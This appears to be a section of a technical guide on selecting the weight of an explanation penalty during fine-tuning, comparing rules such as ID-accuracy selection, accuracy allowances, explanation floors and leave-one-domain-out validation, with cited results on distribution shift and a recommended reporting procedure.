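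With all three features, choosing λ by ID accuracy gives an OOD accuracy 10.4 points lower than the best λ does. The shortcut b helps on the validation data, so this rule favours the model that relies on b most. Using the two-point allowance lowers ID accuracy by 1.3 points and brings OOD accuracy within 0.2 points of the best. But a one-point allowance would have led to λ = 0 again.

The floor of 0.6 lowers ID accuracy by 7.1 points and selects a weight past the peak in OOD accuracy. A floor of 0.4 would have selected the best weight, 1.2, and a floor of 0.7 would have selected the model that uses only *a*, which has an OOD accuracy of 84.1%.

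The ranking changes when a feature is missing. Without c, moving from λ = 0 to 0.75 lowers ID accuracy by 2.4 points. The two-point allowance therefore selects λ = 0, which gives an OOD accuracy 16.6 points below that of the floor. An allowance works only if it covers the ID accuracy lost by relying less on the shortcut. Without b there is no shortcut, so choosing the highest ID accuracy gives a better result than every other rule.

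The knee and the exchange rate do reasonably well in all three cases, but small changes to either rule can change the choice. If the sweep had stopped at 3.75, 0.75 and 1.2 would have been almost tied for the knee. If 0.05 of share were worth one point of accuracy, the exchange rate would select 1.2, and at 0.03 it would select the model that uses only a. λ can't be used as this rate, because it trades one training loss against another, not accuracy against a share of weight.

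### How far ID accuracy can be trusted

Choosing the weight by ID accuracy can also fail on real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and Lin (2022) found cases in which models with higher ID accuracy did worse under shift. They add that earlier studies could miss this pattern because of a biased selection of models. Keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy excludes those that do better under shift.

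*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds tied pairs to the training data of models that predict which of two answers people prefer, to reduce their reliance on misleading cues. ID accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, while accuracy on data where those cues carried no information rose from 71.0% to 81.1%. This change would be acceptable if ID accuracy were allowed to fall by up to two points, but not if the limit were one point.

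When the objectives don't conflict, choosing the weight by ID accuracy can work well. In the SAE-FT sweep by Morelli and colleagues, this would select λ = 50, whose OOD accuracy is within 0.7 points of the best. Choosing the strongest penalty with ID accuracy within half a point of the highest would select λ = 75, which has the best OOD accuracy.

### What an ID allowance protects

Liu and colleagues tested an ID allowance with a different second objective, calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In each training run, they chose among the saved versions of the model within half a point of the best ID accuracy, based on the quality of their probabilities on ID data.

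Over 360 runs on two image benchmarks, calibration on the unseen target improved. OOD accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). The improvement in the second objective therefore held on new data, with no clear loss in average accuracy.

Individual runs were less safe. Across three benchmarks, including the one on which Liu and colleagues had developed the rule, 14.1% of the 540 runs lost at least one point of OOD accuracy, and the worst 5% lost at least three. The allowance limits the loss only on ID validation data, not under shift.

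Removing the accuracy limit gave much worse results. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, choosing by calibration error alone meant using the version saved before any training in about 95% of runs. These versions classified 2% to 3% of target images correctly. A model that gives every class a similar low probability can be well calibrated but useless. Choosing λ by explanation quality alone carries the same risk, because a model that ignores its input can satisfy some explanation losses perfectly.

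### Validating on a different shift

A researcher may have labelled data with a different shift, such as X-rays from a hospital that is in neither the training data nor the target. Choosing λ on these data keeps the test zero-shot, provided that no target data are used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a similar proposal, to choose settings by their results on an external dataset, and note that its validity depends on how closely the datasets are related.

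Validating on another shift is useful when the same kind of feature fails in that shift and in the target. In the three-feature model, a researcher who validates on a shift that breaks b would correctly choose λ = 1.2. If the validation shift breaks c instead, validation accuracy is 97.9% at λ = 0 and lower at every higher value, because the penalty mainly removes b, which still works in that shift. The researcher would then choose λ = 0 and get 79.3% accuracy on the real target.

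A good λ may carry over more easily between similar models. In their searches, Morelli and colleagues chose λ = 70 for both CLIP ViT-B/16 and a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. This evidence is only suggestive, because both models were trained on ImageNet with the same loss.

Another option is to choose the weight with the highest accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, in validation data from the training source. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing by average ID accuracy can give much worse results. But if a method claims not to need group labels, the paper treats them as information the method should not have, because they reveal which combinations will cause trouble.

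Rare groups also make the choice unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes validation data with only two examples of a minority group, where a long search can find a model that gets both right by chance. If 30 models each have a 60% chance of being right on each image, and their errors are independent, about 11 will get both right, and their perfect scores will be almost no help in picking the best model.

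### Leaving out one domain at a time

When the training data come from several domains, such as hospitals or camera locations, each can be held out in turn to represent the target. With three hospitals, a researcher trains on two, tests on the third, and repeats this until each has been left out once. The researcher then trains on all three using the λ with the best average test result.

This procedure assumes that the new hospital will differ from the old ones in much the same way as they differ from one another. If all three share a shortcut, leaving one out will not reveal it. The procedure would also add 120 training runs to the 40 needed for the sweep of eight λ values and five seeds described earlier.

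Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ways of choosing settings in DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with several domains each. They tested nine training methods, with 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. For ordinary training, average accuracy on unseen domains was 67.0% when settings were chosen by ID validation accuracy, 63.8% when they were chosen by leaving out one domain, and 68.9% when they were chosen on the target itself.

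Most of the difference between the first two averages comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. On the other six, the choice of rule makes little difference, with averages of 69.5% for ID validation, 68.7% for leaving out a domain and 70.7% for choosing on the target.

Colored MNIST is the closest of the seven datasets to the problem of choosing λ, because a digit's colour is a shortcut whose link to the label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), one of the nine methods, adds a penalty that favours features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. The search over settings includes the weight of this penalty.

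| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation accuracy | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one domain | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target data | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM looks 11.7 points better than ordinary training when its settings are chosen on the target, but no better when they are chosen by ID accuracy. The search evidently included settings that worked well, but neither rule that avoids target data selected them. Choosing settings by accuracy on a left-out domain probably did so badly because the dataset has only three domains. With one set aside for testing and another left out, each model trains on a single domain, where the link between colour and label never changes.

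Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept results chosen on target data only if researchers label them clearly and don't compare them with baselines tuned without such access. The IRM figures show why, since researchers who reported only the last row could credit the penalty with a gain that its users could not obtain.

### A rule fixed in advance

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better rule, developed on some datasets, would work on others. Zaveri trained image classifiers with 64 combinations of settings such as learning rate and dropout. The rule kept the 16 combinations with the best ID validation accuracy. From these, it chose the one with the highest score, calculated as average accuracy on left-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains.

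Zaveri developed this rule on two datasets and fixed it before running anything on two others, one of wildlife photographs and one of car interiors. Compared with choosing by ID accuracy, it raised OOD accuracy by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. OOD accuracy was higher on five target domains, by up to 2.7 points, and lower on nine, by up to 4.3. The extra validation required 4,896 training runs, on top of 2,688 for ID validation.

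Two other versions considered only combinations within 0.5 or 1 point of the best ID accuracy, which is similar to an ID allowance. Their average effects over four datasets were −0.47 and −0.04 points, and both intervals include zero. Zaveri also picked the best rule on three of the datasets and applied it to the fourth. This did 0.43 points worse on average than always using ID accuracy, so the choice of rule can itself overfit to the benchmarks used to choose it.

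Training noise makes these comparisons harder. In 11 of the 14 tests of the fixed rule, the rule did better on some of the five training seeds and worse on others. If each λ is run only once, another value could easily beat the apparent best on a different seed.

This evidence applies to explanation penalties only by analogy, because Zaveri varied ordinary training settings and the DomainBed methods do not guide explanations. For such settings, choosing by ID accuracy is hard to beat. But an explanation penalty can be designed to suppress features that help on ID data. When those features are shortcuts, choosing the penalty's weight by ID accuracy is biased towards λ = 0.

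### What the explanation is for

Resck and colleagues leave the choice among Pareto-optimal models to the decision-maker, who needs to know who will use the explanations and for what in order to set a sensible floor.

An auditor wants to know what the model relies on, so the floor should apply to faithfulness. A floor on agreement with human rationales could make an audit worse. In the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, a model used gendered pronouns but gave them almost no attention, so it appeared not to rely on them. It would meet such a floor more easily than the original model.

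A developer looking for shortcuts needs a heatmap that highlights the background when the model uses it. A plausibility floor makes no sense for this purpose, and the λ = 0 model may be the most informative to inspect. Once the developer has found a shortcut and raised λ to suppress it, accuracy on images where the shortcut misleads is a better test of whether this worked than the heatmap.

People who act on a model's predictions need explanations that help them notice its mistakes. A user study could set a minimum λ, for example the lowest value at which users catch 60% of the model's errors. Trust ratings are a poor substitute, because people can trust an explanation that doesn't show what the model used.

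If nobody will look at the explanations and the penalty is used only to improve OOD accuracy, there is no reason for a floor.

Whatever the purpose, requiring a minimum score on the guided attribution guarantees little. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, the model trained at λ = 1 would have met a minimum of 75 for the plausibility of attention, although its unguided DecompX scores had hardly changed. A score on familiar data also may not hold on other data. Capping the explanation loss more than doubled the plausibility of attention on the short film reviews used for development, and raised it from 51.9 to 76.0 on 50 Yelp reviews. On full-length film reviews, however, the model trained with the cap scored 68.8, slightly below the ordinary model's 70.0.

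### Cheaper ways to reduce the conflict

The rationales may be causing the conflict, so they are worth checking before accepting a large loss of accuracy. In the three-feature model, the penalty suppresses c only because annotators left it unmarked. If they mark c as well, λ = 0.75 is enough to put 0.67 of the weight on marked features. ID accuracy is then 97.7% and OOD accuracy 90.9%, compared with 92.2% and 88.0% for the model that met the floor with the original marks. The floor is easier to meet when two features count towards it, but if c is a valid reason for the label, it should have counted from the start.

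A different loss may also help, such as the version with true labels that Chefer and colleagues tried, or the simple L2 penalty that nearly matched SAE-FT on the ImageNet shifts.

Averaging weights often takes even less compute, because it needs no new training. In 180 runs on Office-Home, Liu and colleagues averaged saved versions from the same training run and reached 62.6% OOD accuracy. Choosing a single version by ID accuracy gave 60.9%, and their own selection rule gave 61.0%. However, accuracy fell to 48.4% when the stored statistics that the network uses to rescale its internal signals were not recomputed after averaging.

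For CLIP, averaging the original and fine-tuned models is a natural first step, but it can fail when the original model is weak at the task. On wildlife-camera photographs under distribution shift, Morelli and colleagues report that an equal average had a macro F1 of 30.8, compared with 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging also does not directly protect explanations, and it kept far fewer of CLIP's original features than SAE-FT did.

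### A procedure and what to report

1. Before the sweep, write down who will use the explanations, which features might fail on the target, and which data will guide the choice of λ.
2. Fix the rule, including the size of any allowance or floor and how to break ties. If nobody suspects a shortcut or needs the explanations, use ID accuracy. If a shortcut is likely, use an ID allowance. If someone needs the explanations, set a floor on a measure that fits their purpose and that the training did not target.
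3. Make an allowance large enough to cover both noise and the likely cost of giving up the shortcut. With 1,000 validation images and 98% accuracy, the standard error is already 0.44 points. Replacing the background in some validation images gives a rough idea of how much accuracy it supplies.
4. Run the sweep with several seeds, average the results at each λ, and apply the rule to the averages.
5. Compare the chosen model with λ = 0, a tuned L2 penalty and, where possible, averaged weights.
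6. Evaluate on the target only after making the choice, and don't change λ afterwards.

The report should give ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and explanation quality at every λ, with the variation between seeds, so that readers with different priorities can choose their own λ. It should also state the rule the researchers used to choose λ, when they fixed that rule, and every dataset they used to apply it. The accuracy at the λ that performs best on the target data is a useful upper limit, provided the report labels that λ as chosen on target data.
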